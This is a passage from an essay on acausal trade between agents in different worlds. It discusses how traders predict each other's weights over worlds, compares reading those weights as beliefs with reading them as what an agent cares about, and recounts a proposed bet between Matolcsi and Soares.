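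The deal can fall through even at a good rate. Faville mentions that finding the partner may take too many resources, that the buyer may dislike what the partner asks for in return, and that a better offer may use up everything the buyer has.

### Predicting what a partner cares about

The fourth row assumes that the two traders share their weights, but the caring reading gives no reason to expect this. If weights measure how much a trader cares about each world, A has to predict B's weights just as it has to predict that B wants libraries. Suppose A thinks B gives world 1 a weight of 0.4, but B actually gives it 0.2 and its own world 0.8. If k is 2, A needs B to give at least 0.75 units for each unit A gives, and B will give at most 0.5. No trade is possible, and if A goes ahead because of its mistake, it builds libraries and gets nothing in return.

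On the belief reading, A might be able to work out B's weights by reasoning. If Jaynes was right that there is only one correct prior, a rational B starts from the same weights as A, so A can know them without learning anything about B's character. On the caring reading, A can't work them out this way, because B could reason perfectly and still care about the two worlds in any proportion.

Caring less about A's world also gets B better terms. With k at 2 and weights of 0.4 on A's world and 0.6 on its own, B would give at most 1.33 units for each of A's. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, it would give at most 0.86. An agent that could change its own weights might therefore profit by caring less about its partners, as long as the trade still happened. If the weights were beliefs, A could accuse B of distorting them to get better terms, but if they measure how much B cares about each world, B has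 only come to care less about A's.

People in the same world can also disagree about weights. Suppose A has a colleague in world 1 who also wants forests but gives world 2 a weight of only 0.1. With k at 2 and a one-for-one rate, A gains 0.8 from the deal and gives up 0.6, while the colleague gains 0.2 and gives up 0.9. On the belief reading, some fact may make one estimate better than the other. On the caring reading, if neither has made a reasoning error, they can only divide the labour or stop working together.

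Unlike A and the colleague, Matolcsi and Soares had a disagreement that could be put before a judge. They differed over how hard it would be for distant simulators to imitate the machines that really arise, and Matolcsi offered to bet $100 on it, with judges to decide. While they were working out the terms, Soares changed his mind about the main point, because it depended on how much weight various quantum branches have, a question that can be answered with physics.
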